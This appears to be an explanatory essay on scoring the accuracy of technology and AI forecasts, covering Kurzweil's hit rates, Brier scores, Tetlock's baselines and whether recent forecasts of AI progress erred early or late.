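Volunteers' ratings give Kurzweil a hit rate of 27 per cent if only "true" counts, 43 per cent if "weakly true" counts as well, and 48 per cent if the scorer also drops the unclassifiable statements. Assessments that he commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94 per cent) and 127 of 147 (86 per cent). The difference between these results and the volunteers' is larger than the difference between ways of counting the volunteers' ratings, which is a good reason not to let forecasters score their own predictions.

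Armstrong and colleagues found Kurzweil's score of 42 per cent (their sum of rounded shares) impressive because many of his statements were specific. They admitted that it is very hard to judge afterwards how obvious a prediction was. Kurzweil's statements cover ten years of consumer technology, much of which followed from steady growth in computing power. The score is fair evidence that he could extend that trend, but much weaker evidence for a predicted date of human-level AI, which may depend on new ideas.

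Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts, on any topic, made at least ten years ahead. He found a few, including reviews by Albright and by Kott and Perconti, and commissioned the researchers behind another to do a follow-up. His main conclusion was that it is difficult to learn much from any of them.

Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. In 1967 somebody predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. The scorers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters also gave no level of confidence, without which a hit rate means little. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time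 scores 0.25 if they gave each one a well-judged 50 per cent chance, and 0.41 if they gave each one an overconfident 90 per cent.

A hit rate also needs a baseline, because anyone can be right nearly every time by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the political experts he studied fixed options, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so that he could compare their accuracy with the one-third expected from random guessing. Their accuracy declined towards chance at about five years, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. There is little reason to expect forecasters to do better with the arrival of human-level AI, since it has no history like that of elections or borders from which to estimate how often things change.

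Collections of recent AI forecasts avoid some of these problems, but they disagree about the direction of the error. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, which looked from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum also describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. In 2022 and 2023, however, language models progressed faster than most experts expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

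Whether forecasts for 2025 overestimated or underestimated AI depends on whose forecasts are scored. The predictions about that year in *2025 in AI predictions* mostly overestimated it. Benjamin Todd scored a panel's forecasts over a similar period and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. The first collection consists of notable public predictions, and its author concedes that people who make these are more likely to expect impressive results soon. The panel's members had to answer regardless of their views. Someone who used only one of these collections to correct today's predicted dates for human-level AI could move them in the wrong direction.

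The accuracy of forecasts also varies with the type of task. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists AI milestones with what appear to be the years forecasters expected AI to reach them and the years it did. AI could write Python code for a standard sorting algorithm in 2021, five years earlier than forecast. Forecasters had also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but it still couldn't when the table was published.

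When a target requires AI to master every task, predictions that are too early don't cancel out predictions that are too late. Suppose someone expects AI to master three tasks in 2025, 2030 and 2035, and it masters them in 2020, 2030 and 2040. The average error is zero, but AI that can do all three arrives five years later than predicted.
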